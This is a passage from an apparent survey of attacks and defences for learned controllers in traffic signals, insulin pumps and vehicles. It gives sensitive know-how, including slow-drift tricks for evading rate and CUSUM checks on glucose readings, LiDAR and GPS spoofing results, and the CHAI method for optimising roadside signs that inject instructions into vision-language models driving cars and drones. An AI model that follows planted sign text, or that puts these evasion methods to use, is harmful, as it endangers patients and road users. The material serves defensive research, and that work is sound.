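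The size of a change also depends on where the defender measures it. In the attack on I-SIG, the attacker altered one vehicle's claimed position, and the queue-estimation software turned this into a long line of stopped cars, which it passed to the planner. A limit on changes to individual messages would do little to bound the resulting change in the queue. If a controller reads a list of vehicles, a fake vehicle adds an entry instead of changing an existing number, so the distance used in these certificates does not apply.

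To detect fake vehicles, the controller needs evidence that does not come from the attacker. Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, compare the reports with data from cameras and other roadside sensors. Cameras see about 100 metres up the road, but the radios reach more than 300, so an attacker can claim to be a vehicle out of view. For those vehicles the detector uses a model of how drivers follow each other, in which each car repeats the movements of the car in front after a short lag and at a certain distance. The detector starts with vehicles that the sensors have confirmed and works outwards, estimating where the next ones should be. It then recalculates the signal plan without each of the most suspicious vehicles in turn, to find which are causing the traffic delay.

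In simulations of Chen and colleagues' two attacks on I-SIG, the detector caught at least 95% of attempts, with a false-alarm rate of at most 7%. The false-alarm rate rose by up to five percentage points when the detector ran live and could wait only briefly for more vehicles to come into view. The same comparison should help against Saleh and colleagues' fake queues. In the driving model, stopped vehicles stand 6 to 10 metres apart, so ten fake vehicles would need 60 to 100 metres of lane, and a camera at the junction would show that much of that space was empty.

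## Insulin dosing: false glucose readings within the plausible range

An automated insulin pump usually relies on a single glucose sensor, so it has no independent reading to check against, and the person wearing it may be asleep. People with type 1 diabetes no longer produce insulin, the hormone that lets the body's tissues absorb glucose from the blood, so they have to inject it. Too much can kill within hours and too little within days, and nobody can remove insulin once the pump has delivered it. An attacker who falsely raises the sensor's readings can therefore cause an overdose without tampering with the pump.

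None of the attacks in this section involved a patient. Most ran on recorded data or in simulators, and one used a real pump that nobody was wearing. One defence has controlled a real patient's pump for months, though nobody attacked it.

### From the sensor to the pump

*Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical insulin-dosing system. A continuous glucose monitor takes a reading about every five minutes and sends it to a phone app over Bluetooth. The app passes it to a server, where a model predicts the patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead from recent readings, insulin doses and meals. The app then shows the patient a recommended dose or sends it straight to the pump. Different companies often make the parts. One app approved in the United States works with nine models of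 glucose monitor, so its developers cannot know which sensor a given patient will use or what security flaws that sensor has.

Prediction matters because injected insulin can take six hours to act fully. A common way to calculate a dose is

$$\text{dose} = \frac{G_{\text{predicted}} - G_{\text{target}}}{C} - I_{\text{active}}$$

where $C$, the correction factor, is how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose, and $I_{\text{active}}$ is insulin from earlier doses that has yet to act.

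Suppose a hypothetical patient's glucose is steady at 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 110 and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. With no insulin still active, a correct prediction gives a dose of 0.2 units. If false readings make the model predict 200, the dose is 1.8 units, which would lower the patient's glucose by 90, to about 30 mg/dL. Anything below 70 counts as hypoglycaemia, which can cause seizures, unconsciousness and death.

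Subtracting the active insulin stops the controller from ordering another 1.8 units five minutes later. But if the false prediction stays at 200, the controller replaces insulin as the body uses it. By the time half of the first dose has acted, true glucose has fallen to 75 and the controller has ordered another 0.9 units, so 1.8 units have yet to act. A real body would release some glucose as the level fell, so these figures are only a rough guide.

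### An attack on recorded patient data

Elnawawy and colleagues assumed an attacker who can intercept the Bluetooth link and change only the glucose readings. The attacker can also read the meals, insulin doses and other data on the patient's phone, which helps in choosing false readings that fit them. The commercial app's prediction model is confidential, so the team instead attacked a published neural network for sequences. Its typical error without an attack was about 18 mg/dL.

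The records came from OhioT1DM, a public dataset, and covered six patients for eight weeks each. An automatic search looked for changes to the glucose readings that would push the model's prediction into the high range, which starts at 125 mg/dL for someone who has not eaten and at 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal. False readings had to lie between the relevant threshold and 499 mg/dL, the highest value in the dataset. The table shows how often the model then predicted high glucose for a patient whose level was normal or low.

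| True glucose | Patient's state | Most resistant patient | Most vulnerable patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | after a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | after a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

Every false reading was high, so a model that repeated its latest input would have failed every time. The lower figures are therefore more informative. For some patients, the model often predicted a normal level despite a false high reading. Elnawawy and colleagues suspect that a richer history made these patients' models more robust. The attack succeeded less often after meals, when it had to move the prediction further.

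The experiment tested the model's predictions but not the insulin doses that would follow from them. A false forecast of 181 after a meal counted as a success, as did one of 400, but the correction factor above gives a dose of 1.4 units for the first and 5.8 for the second. The success rates therefore measure how often the model was wrong about the patient's state, not how many patients would have been harmed.

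### Range checks and rate checks

A range check rejects readings outside fixed limits. It catches a broken sensor that reports zero, but it has to accept every level that a patient might reach. People with diabetes do reach 200, and sometimes 400, and they most need insulin at those levels. A check with an upper limit of 499 would pass every false reading in the experiment. Each reading is false only because it differs from the patient's actual glucose at that moment, and a range check cannot detect that difference.

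A limit on the rate of change also compares each reading with the previous one, but an attacker can evade it with a slow drift, as with the thermostat. If the app rejects any change of more than 15 mg/dL between readings, an attacker who makes each false reading 10 mg/dL higher than the last can still take the reported level from 120 to 200 in 40 minutes. A rise like this also looks like the effect of a meal. The app could ask whether the patient has eaten, but people often forget to record meals, and an attacker who can read the phone can wait until the patient has recorded one.

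The rate limit still rules out the quickest attacks and gives the patient 40 minutes to notice that something is wrong. But it can also reject a true reading when glucose is falling fast, which is when the pump most urgently needs to stop. A sensible design would refuse to add insulin in response to a sudden rise but still let a sudden fall suspend delivery. An attacker could exploit this by faking falls, but a lack of insulin harms the patient more slowly than an overdose.

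*DSTAN-Med* (2026), which combines a learned detector with a filter for physiological plausibility, considers two attacks on bedside monitors. An attacker can keep readings below the alarm level to hide an emergency, or trigger so many false alarms that staff stop responding. The second attack exploits the defence, so a stricter filter can make it easier.

### Staying just under a limit on the dose

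A system can also check the dose. In *ReLUSyn*, Kashyap, Iqbal and colleagues (2020) attacked an artificial pancreas made of three neural networks. One network chose the next dose from the last 37 glucose readings and the 37 matching insulin values, about three hours of data. The other two had learned the lowest and highest safe doses and raised an alarm if the chosen dose fell outside those limits. The attacker aimed to keep the dose just below the upper limit.

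This was a white-box attack. Each unit in the dosing network outputs its weighted total if that total is positive and zero otherwise, so the whole network consists of linear pieces. A standard optimisation program can search such a function exactly. With $F$ the network, $x$ the true inputs and $u$ the alarm limit, the program solves

$$\max_{\Delta} \; F(x + \Delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\Delta) \le u, \quad |\Delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

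and then finds the smallest $\Delta$ that achieves that dose.

In the main test, the correct dose was 204, and no input could change by more than 5. Changing a single input never raised the dose to 210. Changing two inputs did so for 13 of the 2,701 possible pairs, but never raised it above 215. Changing all 74 inputs raised it by up to about 8%, to 220–221. This fits the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues that many small changes in the right directions add up. Each calculation took less than a tenth of a second, so an attacker could repeat it for every new reading.

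Kashyap and colleagues argue that many small overdoses could add up to a lethal one. They did not connect the network to a simulated patient. They also give the doses in mg/dL, a unit of glucose concentration, so it is hard to say how much insulin an increase of 17 represents.

### Training detectors on the least vulnerable patients

Fixed limits and rate limits cannot recognise a plausible false reading, so researchers have trained anomaly detectors to examine patterns across readings. But patients differ a great deal. A detector trained on data from a patient whose glucose is often at 220 will treat 220 as ordinary and miss a false reading of 220 for another patient.

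Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, therefore trained detectors only on the patients whose predictions were hardest to falsify. They repeated the 2024 attack on twelve OhioT1DM patients and gave each moment a risk score

$$R_t = S\,(y_t - \tilde{y}_t)^2$$

where $y_t$ is the prediction from honest readings and $\tilde{y}_t$ the prediction under attack. The weight $S$ runs from 2, when the attack makes a normal level look low, to 64, when it makes a low level look high. Turning a normal prediction of 90 into a high one of 210, for example, scores $32 \times 120^2 = 460{,}800$. The team then grouped patients whose scores followed similar patterns over time. Three of the twelve formed the less vulnerable group.

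The study tested three kinds of detector. A nearest-neighbour detector compares a new reading with the most similar ones in its training data. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around normal data and flags whatever falls outside. MAD-GAN, which uses a generative adversarial network, combines a reconstruction error, like that of the water-plant autoencoders, with a second network's score for how real the data look.

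Training on only the three less vulnerable patients, rather than all twelve, raised recall by 27.5% for the nearest-neighbour detector and 16.8% for the support vector machine. MAD-GAN's recall stayed at 1 with a quarter of the training data. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, fell by 5% for the nearest-neighbour detector, rose by 7.5% for the support vector machine and hardly changed for MAD-GAN. For the first two detectors, training on three randomly chosen patients gave lower recall than training on the less vulnerable three, so the gain did not come simply from using less data.

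Two of the chosen patients had the highest proportion of readings in the normal range. Training a detector on their data gives it a narrow range of normal readings, which helps it catch false high readings but could also make it flag real ones from a patient whose glucose is poorly controlled. The precision figures suggest that few such false alarms occurred on the test data. In daily use, attacks would be extremely rare, so almost all alarms would be false. A monitor takes 288 readings a day, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day.

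A group of three patients is also very small, so replacing one would change a third of the training data. Elnawawy and colleagues used the same attack to choose the patients and to test the detectors, and they set the weights $S$ without advice from diabetes specialists. They also list changes in patients over time as a limitation, since a patient who is less vulnerable today may not be next year.

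Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, address several of these points. They add two large hospital datasets, test five detectors against four attacks, and estimate the weights from data. They also mix attacked readings from the less vulnerable patients into the training data, so that the detector does not learn too narrow a definition of normal. Recall rose by an average of 16.2% against the black-box attack, but only 3.93% against white-box attacks.

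The largest gain, 89.8%, came from a hospital dataset in which the false pacemaker rates lay between 150 and 200 beats per minute. The highest real rate in that dataset was 130, so a simple range check would have caught all the false ones. For most of the detectors, *ROAST* also set the alarm threshold by assuming that about half of the data were attacks. This is reasonable for that training mixture but would cause constant alarms on a patient's phone. The attacker in *ROAST* does not know that a detector exists. An adaptive attacker could look for readings that mislead both the prediction model and the detector.

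### GlucOS: limiting what a learned model can do

A different approach limits the damage a wrong learned model can do. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) is an insulin delivery system in which patients can use any prediction model, even a malicious one. A small trusted program on the phone reads the glucose sensor, decides which dose to allow and checks what reaches the pump.

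Every five minutes, the trusted program gets an insulin rate from each of two models. The learned model predicts what will happen, for example after a meal, to adjust insulin early. The trusted model is a fallback that is safe on its own but slow, and it reacts only to current measurements and the insulin still active. It is a simple feedback controller of a kind engineers have used for decades, and diabetes specialists can check its logic.

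The limit on the learned model rests on an observation about physiology. Over a long enough period, every correct dosing method has to deliver the same total amount of insulin, because the food eaten and the glucose released by the body determine how much the patient needs. A good prediction changes only the timing. The learned model can therefore run ahead of the trusted one, but only by a limited amount. In simplified form,

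$$\sum_{\text{last 3 hours}} \big(u_{\text{learned}} - u_{\text{trusted}}\big) \;\le\; 3b$$

where $u$ is the insulin each model orders and $b$ is the patient's background need per hour, the amount required even without food. If the learned model has used up its allowance, the program cuts its dose back to the limit.

Suppose the patient needs 0.8 units of background insulin an hour, so the allowance is 2.4 units. The true prediction is 200 mg/dL, and the trusted model orders 1.8 units as before. A malicious model orders ten times as much, 18 units, which the cap cuts to 4.2. The extra 2.4 units alone could lower glucose by 120 mg/dL, but the trusted model now withholds the background insulin, and the glucose the body releases over the next three hours offsets the excess. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that the patient may still have low glucose for a while.

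They tested the cap on 21 simulated patients. The table gives the average share of time that glucose spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The American Diabetes Association recommends at least 70%.

| Who chooses the dose | Time in range |
|---|---|
| Trusted model alone | 82.5% |
| Learned model, no cap | 88.4% |
| Learned model with cap | 86.8% |
| Malicious tenfold model, no cap | 0% |
| Malicious tenfold model with cap | 78.2% |

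Without the cap, the malicious model kept every simulated patient hypoglycaemic all the time. With it, patients did only about four percentage points worse than under the trusted model alone. The cap reduced the performance of a well-behaved learned model by less than two points.

Venugopalan and colleagues aimed to keep hypoglycaemia below 4% of the time, but for the capped attack they report only the average time in range. The remaining 21.8% could be mostly high glucose, which does slow damage, or could include dangerous lows. They also tested extreme attacks but not subtle ones. They describe the simulator as approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2026) points out that it is an open-source implementation, not the commercial version that the FDA accepted. The simulator also leaves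 out influences such as illness and dehydration.

### Checks on the pump and on the body

The driver, the software that translates doses into pump commands, is long and complicated. If it sends an order for 3 units twice, the patient gets 6. GlucOS therefore compares each of the driver's commands with the trusted program's order. If they differ, it blocks further commands and hands control to the patient. If the driver fails to pass on an order to stop, GlucOS itself sends the order to the pump. The team attached a real pump to a stuffed animal and altered the driver so that it added, dropped and changed commands. The check caught every manipulation, and raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by a patient.

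Another check compares the patient's glucose with the level expected from the insulin delivered. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, GlucOS stops delivering insulin. If the mismatch lasts more than two hours, GlucOS alerts the patient and switches to manual dosing. Exercise or a pump needle that has slipped into a vein can cause such a rapid fall.

Seven people used GlucOS, but only one let it control a pump. He began in November 2023 and switched to the learned model at the end of January 2024. In the week the paper reports, his time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% under the trusted model, and he had no hypoglycaemia. The two models' doses matched 33% of the time. The pump received the learned model's dose another 40% of the time and the trusted model's dose the remaining 27%. Over a later 90-day period, his glucose failed the body check 9% of the time,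 but never for more than 65 minutes in a row.

The other six, students with type 1 diabetes, used only the warnings. GlucOS fits a straight line to the last 20 minutes of readings and warns the user if the line will reach a low level within 15 minutes. Over two months, the students' average time in hypoglycaemia fell from 2.7% to 1.6%. Venugopalan and colleagues regard these warnings as a last line of defence, because a person who receives one in time can eat sugar.

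### Why the cap does not stop a false reading

GlucOS assumes that the glucose sensor and its link have not been compromised. If a patient's true glucose is 120 but the sensor link delivers 200, both models receive 200. The trusted model calculates a dose of 1.8 units, and the learned model may do the same, in which case the cap on the difference between them has no effect. The driver passes on the dose correctly, so the pump check passes. The alert extrapolates from the false readings, so it does not predict low glucose. The body check detects unexpected falls in glucose, but the attacker can keep the reported level high while the true level drops.

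The cap limits how far a bad model's dose can depart from the trusted model's, but a false reading changes the trusted model's dose too. A fixed ceiling on total insulin would limit both kinds of attack. But it would have to be high enough for a large meal, and 1.8 units is a small dose compared with what many meals require.

The proofs that accompany GlucOS depend on the same assumption. Venugopalan and colleagues used a program verifier to check the most sensitive code and found nine bugs, mostly in minor parts such as user settings. The proof of the body check uses a separate variable for the patient's true glucose, which is not available to the running software. The proof holds only if each reading is within the manufacturer's stated error of that true value. An attacker who adds 80 mg/dL to the readings violates this condition without changing the code.

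*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to closing this gap. Its safety program sits between the controller and the pump and predicts the patient's glucose up to two hours ahead. If the forecast leaves the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, the program plans a return to that range and replaces the controller's commands. In 6,545 simulated runs where a fault or attack in the controller would have caused harm, the program kept glucose within the range in 92.8%. It intervened unnecessarily in 5.4% of 11,095 harmless runs, without causing new danger.

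The main design also assumes honest readings, but the paper includes a test without that assumption. A second model predicts each new reading $\hat{x}_t$ from earlier readings and doses, and CUSUM, the method from the simulated water plant, adds up the errors:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + |x_t - \hat{x}_t| - \beta\big)$$

The allowance $\beta$ keeps ordinary errors from accumulating. When $S_t$ passes a threshold, the system stops using the sensor's readings and calculates the patient's expected current glucose from the last trustworthy ones. With falsified readings, the success rate fell only from 92.8% to 88.7%. The share of runs in which glucose went below 70 rose from 0.7% to 3.5%, but the lowest level was about 64.

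An attacker who changes the readings gradually may do better than these figures suggest. If the allowance is 3 mg/dL and the predictions are otherwise perfect, an offset that grows by 3 mg/dL with each reading never raises the total above zero. After 27 readings, or two and a quarter hours, the offset is 81 mg/dL. If the controller keeps the reported level near its target of 110, the true level is then about 30. Zhou and colleagues tested small falsifications over an extended period and found that they did not change the doses enough to cause harm, but they do not say how large the offsets became. Real patients eat, exercise and fall ill in ways that a simulator leaves out, so a usable allowance might have to be larger than one tuned in simulation. Once the system stops using the sensor's readings, its calculated glucose level will not account for any meal that the patient forgets to record.

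*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) proposes a more general way to recover. The method combines alarms from several detectors to work out which sensors an attacker has probably compromised, makes small test movements to tell the possibilities apart, and switches off the suspect sensors. It outperformed earlier methods on an inverted pendulum, a standard balancing problem in control engineering. If an insulin system switched off its only glucose sensor, it would have to rely on finger-prick tests that the patient does by hand. Test movements would also mean giving or withholding insulin just to check the sensor.

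Authenticating the Bluetooth link would stop the 2024 attack, but not altered sensor firmware or radio interference with the measurement. Elnawawy and colleagues also reviewed 20 machine-learning medical devices that the FDA had approved by late 2022, and found that over 80% of the manufacturers either published nothing about how they had assessed security risks or used inadequate methods. Even manufacturers that considered security rarely examined the sensors that other companies would connect to their devices. The FDA guidance that Elnawawy and colleagues examined focused on communication between medical devices and computer networks, so it did not cover interference with the glucose meter.

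## Cars and drones: signals and signs that mislead sensors

Self-driving cars and drones usually have cameras, a satellite-navigation receiver and motion sensors, and many also have a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. An attacker can mislead any of these from outside with a laser, a radio transmitter or a printed sign. Encryption does not prevent this, because the readings are already false when they are encrypted.

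Researchers have tried several of these attacks on real vehicles, but only on closed roads, and all the high-speed tests used a human driver. The rest of the evidence comes from simulators and from models shown prepared images.

### False laser returns

A LiDAR sends out short pulses of infrared light in many directions and times the echoes. Light covers the distance $d$ twice, so an echo that arrives after time $t$ gives

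$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. The echo from a car 30 metres away takes 200 nanoseconds. If a stronger pulse from an attacker's laser arrives after 133 nanoseconds, the sensor records a point at 20 metres instead. A detector, usually a neural network, then searches the resulting cloud of points for the shapes of cars and pedestrians.

A few false LiDAR points are not enough to make driving software detect an obstacle. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, a 2021 survey, describes an early experiment in which relayed pulses made a LiDAR register two nonexistent walls. But when *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) replayed recorded false pulses to the driving software Baidu Apollo, none of the attempts produced an obstacle. A real vehicle seven metres ahead covers a much wider angle and returns many more points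 than the attacker's laser could fake.

Attackers can also make real objects disappear by sending strong pulses so rapidly that the LiDAR records false distances in place of the true echoes. A pedestrian then shows up only as scattered points. The attacker doesn't need to know where the LiDAR is pointing at each moment, as they would to add a convincing object. Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that depend on predicting it. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pulses in pairs with a varying gap and ignoring echoes with the wrong gap.

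An attacker may not need a laser to deceive a LiDAR. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors instead, in tests with real vehicles. The tests were limited to low speeds, dry weather and one family of spinning sensors, and the paper leaves false braking on motorways to future work.

### Hiding a pedestrian from a car at 60 km/h

Until recently, researchers had attacked LiDARs only from within 15 metres and on vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built a roadside device that finds a LiDAR by its infrared light, tracks it and aims lasers at it from 110 metres away. They tested it on a private road against a car with a LiDAR on its roof, while a pedestrian stood two metres from the lane.

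The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The Hesai sensor has pulse fingerprinting, so the team used a modified attack that fires only while the LiDAR is scanning the pedestrian's direction. The laser can cool between these bursts and therefore pulse faster, which makes its pulses more likely to match the gap by chance.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack at 60 km/h | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack at 60 km/h |
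|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |

The attack on the Livox sensor worked almost perfectly down to 20 metres, which is the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. The attack on the Hesai sensor was weaker, and the results are harder to interpret. Sato and colleagues attribute the weakness to their receiver, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light and so did not trigger the laser. But between 20 and 30 metres the detector was poor even without the attack, missing the pedestrian about as often as it did with it.

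Because a person drove the car, these tests show what the detector missed but not what a self-driving car would have done. The team also assumed a flat, straight road and a LiDAR at a known height. They told companies that use LiDAR about the attack before publishing, and they note that commercial robotaxis may have their own countermeasures.

### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites. An error of a tenth of a microsecond in one arrival time changes the measured distance to that satellite by 30 metres. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and most civilian ones carry no proof of their origin, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them with imitations.

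A vehicle following a route then corrects for a false reading, as the thermostat did. If the false signals show a drone three metres left of its route, it flies three metres to the right, and its display shows it back on course. Here too, an attacker can avoid a sudden jump in the readings by shifting the false position slowly.

In a test described in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* (2017), Bhatti and Humphreys used false GPS signals to control the course of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean, with the owner's consent. They showed that such a deviation can look like the effect of a slowly changing ocean current. In June 2017, ships near the Russian port of Novorossiysk reported positions at an airport on land, and the US Maritime Administration warned of GPS interference in the area. The ships in both cases used ordinary navigation equipment, with no learned controller.

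Many self-driving cars find their position by matching LiDAR scans to a detailed map, so attacks on the LiDAR can also mislead navigation. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) looks for the places along a route where false laser points would most disturb this matching. In experiments with real ground vehicles, it caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular localisation programs.

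Such attacks often fail in city streets and buildings, where the scan contains plenty of true detail to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) makes them more effective there by moving the false points over time in a pattern that the matching program interprets as the vehicle's own motion. The paper also presents a defence based on dead reckoning, which calculates a vehicle's position from its last known position and its movements since. Inertial sensors inside the vehicle measure those movements, so the attacker's laser does not affect the measurements. The defence detected the attack and reduced the resulting drift.

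Dead reckoning can replace the other sensors only briefly, because its errors accumulate. If an accelerometer reads 0.05 m/s² too high, the calculated position is wrong by 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute.

### Repeated patterns and stereo cameras

Some vehicles judge distance with a stereo camera, two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears at different places in the two images, and a distant one at almost the same place. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have focal length $f$ in pixels, an object whose position differs by $s$ pixels is at distance

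$$Z = \frac{fB}{s}$$

The software first has to find the same point in both images, and repeated patterns make the match ambiguous. In an invented example, the cameras are 30 centimetres apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so the back of a van 15 metres ahead shifts by 20 pixels between the images. If someone covers it with stripes that appear five pixels apart, the software may match each stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 25 pixels, which puts the van at 12 metres, or 15 pixels, which puts it at 20 metres.

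In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described an attack in which Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system of the car behind underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small pattern in the right place can be enough, and an ordinary fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

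The team found the weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in neural networks. They changed the conventional software to recognise repetition and avoid choosing a wrong match, and they also modified the neural networks. They tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle. The announcement gives no success rates for the attack or the defences. The paper is due at a security conference in November.

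### Signs that give orders

Some experimental cars and drones use a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text, to choose their actions from camera images. Such a model may follow instructions written on a roadside sign, much as a language model that reads logs may follow instructions planted in them.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, presents a method for designing such signs. In the study, the attacker can place a sign in view, knows the model's task and instructions, and can send the model test images, but has no access to the vehicle or the model's internals.

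A plain order often fails. In one example, a driving model ignored a one-word sign telling it to go ahead and stopped for pedestrians, but the same word in different colours made it drive on. The attacker therefore searches for wording and colours that work across many images of a scene:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i; \pi)) = y_i\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the design of the sign, $g$ adds it to image $I_i$, $p$ is the vehicle's normal instructions to the model, and $f$ is the model's answer. The sum counts the images for which the model gives $y_i$, the answer the attacker wants.

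The search has two stages. A second language model proposes short phrases, is told which ones failed and proposes others, until it has a short list. An optimisation program then tries random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps the most successful and tries similar ones. The search needs only the target model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

Burbano and colleagues tested three tasks. One drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing, another had to use a program called CloudTrack to find a police car, and a driving system called DriveLM had to choose a car's next action. The researchers used GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's answer.

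| Task | GPT-4o, images used in the search | GPT-4o, new images | InternVL, images used in the search | InternVL, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 72.8% | 71.4% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Finding a car | 92.0% | 91.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| Driving (DriveLM) | 81.8% | 81.9% | 54.7% | 51.3% |

The first version of the paper reported 68.1% for the landing task. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer for at most 2% of the new images. InternVL did so for 15% to 33%, so the sign made much less difference to it, especially in driving. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was more vulnerable because it reads text better. If they are right, a more capable model is not necessarily safer. Both models date from 2024, and they tested no newer ones.

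Wording mattered more than colour, but optimising both worked better than optimising either alone. On the landing task, GPT-4o followed the sign 6.3% of the time when the team optimised only the colours of a poorly chosen phrase, 25.5% when they used phrases from their list in plain colours, and 72.8% when they optimised both. Designing a separate sign for each image raised the rate to 84.4%, but those signs worked only 48.4% of the time on new images.

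The landing attack also worked in a closed loop, where each decision changes what the camera sees next. In AirSim, a drone simulator, a sign marking a cluttered roof as safe diverted the drone there in 92% of flights. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

Finally, the team tested printed signs on a small robot car with another robot in its path. GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on the other robot and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL, the rates were 54.3% and 42.1%, compared with 17.4%. The models were responding to photographs from the robot's camera, so these rates measure wrong commands, not collisions. In one answer, GPT-4o identified a possible collision but still gave the command to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

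Removing all text from the images would stop the attack but would also hide stop signs and the boards that road workers hold up. In slides for a 2026 conference, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues add that it is unclear how a vehicle could tell which signs are legitimate, since some legitimate signs move. Authentication works in a household with a few known speakers but not on a public street. The paper concludes that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction suits its situation. The robot's photographs suggest that GPT-4o cannot do this reliably, because it detected the danger and drove on. A simple range sensor that stopped the robot in front of any obstacle, regardless of the model's output, would have protected it.

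### From a wrong detection to a crash

A missed pedestrian leads to a collision only if the rest of the system fails to correct the error. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, sets out the conditions for each step from sensor error to collision. To cause a crash by hiding an object from a LiDAR, the attacker has to keep it hidden almost continuously, at close range, and the car has to give more weight to its LiDAR than to its other sensors. An attack on localisation can succeed even if it is less continuous, because position errors accumulate.

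Continuity matters because cars track objects over time. A tracker usually keeps a known object for a while after detections stop, and requires several detections before it accepts a new one. In the 60 km/h test, the car took 0.6 seconds to go from 30 to 20 metres, which allows six scans at a typical ten per second. If the Livox detector's misses were independent, a 96% miss rate would leave a 22% chance of detecting the pedestrian at least once in those six scans. One detection might not be enough to start a new track, but it could preserve an existing one.

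Late braking also reduces the harm. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the lane and the car first detects them from 20 metres away. If the car takes half a second to react, it travels eight metres before the brakes act and hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h instead of 60.

Sato and colleagues also tested a self-driving vehicle, a PIXKIT development platform running the open-source program Autoware.ai. It normally stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack it failed to detect the mock car and hit it at about 5 km/h. In another test, the vehicle was driving at up to 15 km/h when the attack made it detect a wall that did not exist, and it stopped until the attack ended. Both were closed-loop failures on a real vehicle, but the vehicle used an older LiDAR without the newer protections, and it found obstacles by grouping nearby points, without a neural network.

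According to daily.dev, however, a study presented in 2025 tested published attacks on traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars and found that some succeeded every time against one function but did not work in general. One reason was that the systems store the locations of signs they have detected. An attacker therefore has to hide a stop sign from the moment it comes into view, because a single early detection stays in memory.

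The way a car combines its sensors also affects which errors an attacker can cause more easily. If the car brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by making one sensor detect a wall that isn't there, but can hide a pedestrian only by fooling every sensor that could see one. If it brakes only when all the sensors agree, the attacker has to fool them all to stop it with a false wall, but can hide a pedestrian by fooling just one. Most designs fall between these two rules.

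### How many false sensors a vehicle can tolerate

Suppose a car measures its speed in three ways and gets 20, 20 and 35 metres per second. If at most one reading is false, the true speed must be 20, because any other value would make at least two readings wrong. The average, 25, would be wrong by 5, and an attacker could increase the error by raising the third reading. The median stays at 20 however large the false reading is.

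If the true speed is 20 and the attacker controls two of the three readings, the readings could be 20, 35 and 35. They would be the same if the true speed were 35 and someone had falsified only the first. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart from these readings alone.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi generalised this in 2014, in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems under Adversarial Attacks*. For a linear system without noise, the controller can recover the true state despite any $q$ falsified sensors if and only if the state can still be worked out after removing any $2q$ sensors. The factor of two arises because, as in the example, two different states can both fit the data if a different group of $q$ sensors is assumed to be false in each case. Only the sensors outside both groups can distinguish the two states.

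If there are $p$ sensors and each can determine the state by itself, one sensor has to be left over, so

$$p - 2q \ge 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{p}{2}$$

A system can therefore recover the truth as long as fewer than half of its sensors are false. It can tolerate one false sensor out of three or four, and two out of five.

Real readings contain noise, so the attacker can still shift the median slightly. If the honest sensors read 19.8 and 20.3, the median of the three always lies between those two values, so the attacker can move it by at most half a metre per second. A controller that averages its sensors by precision lacks this protection. If the sensor that reads 35 is normally ten times as precise as the other two, the usual weights are 100, 1 and 1, and the combined speed is 34.7. A car that relies mainly on its LiDAR faces the same danger.

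### One cause, several false readings

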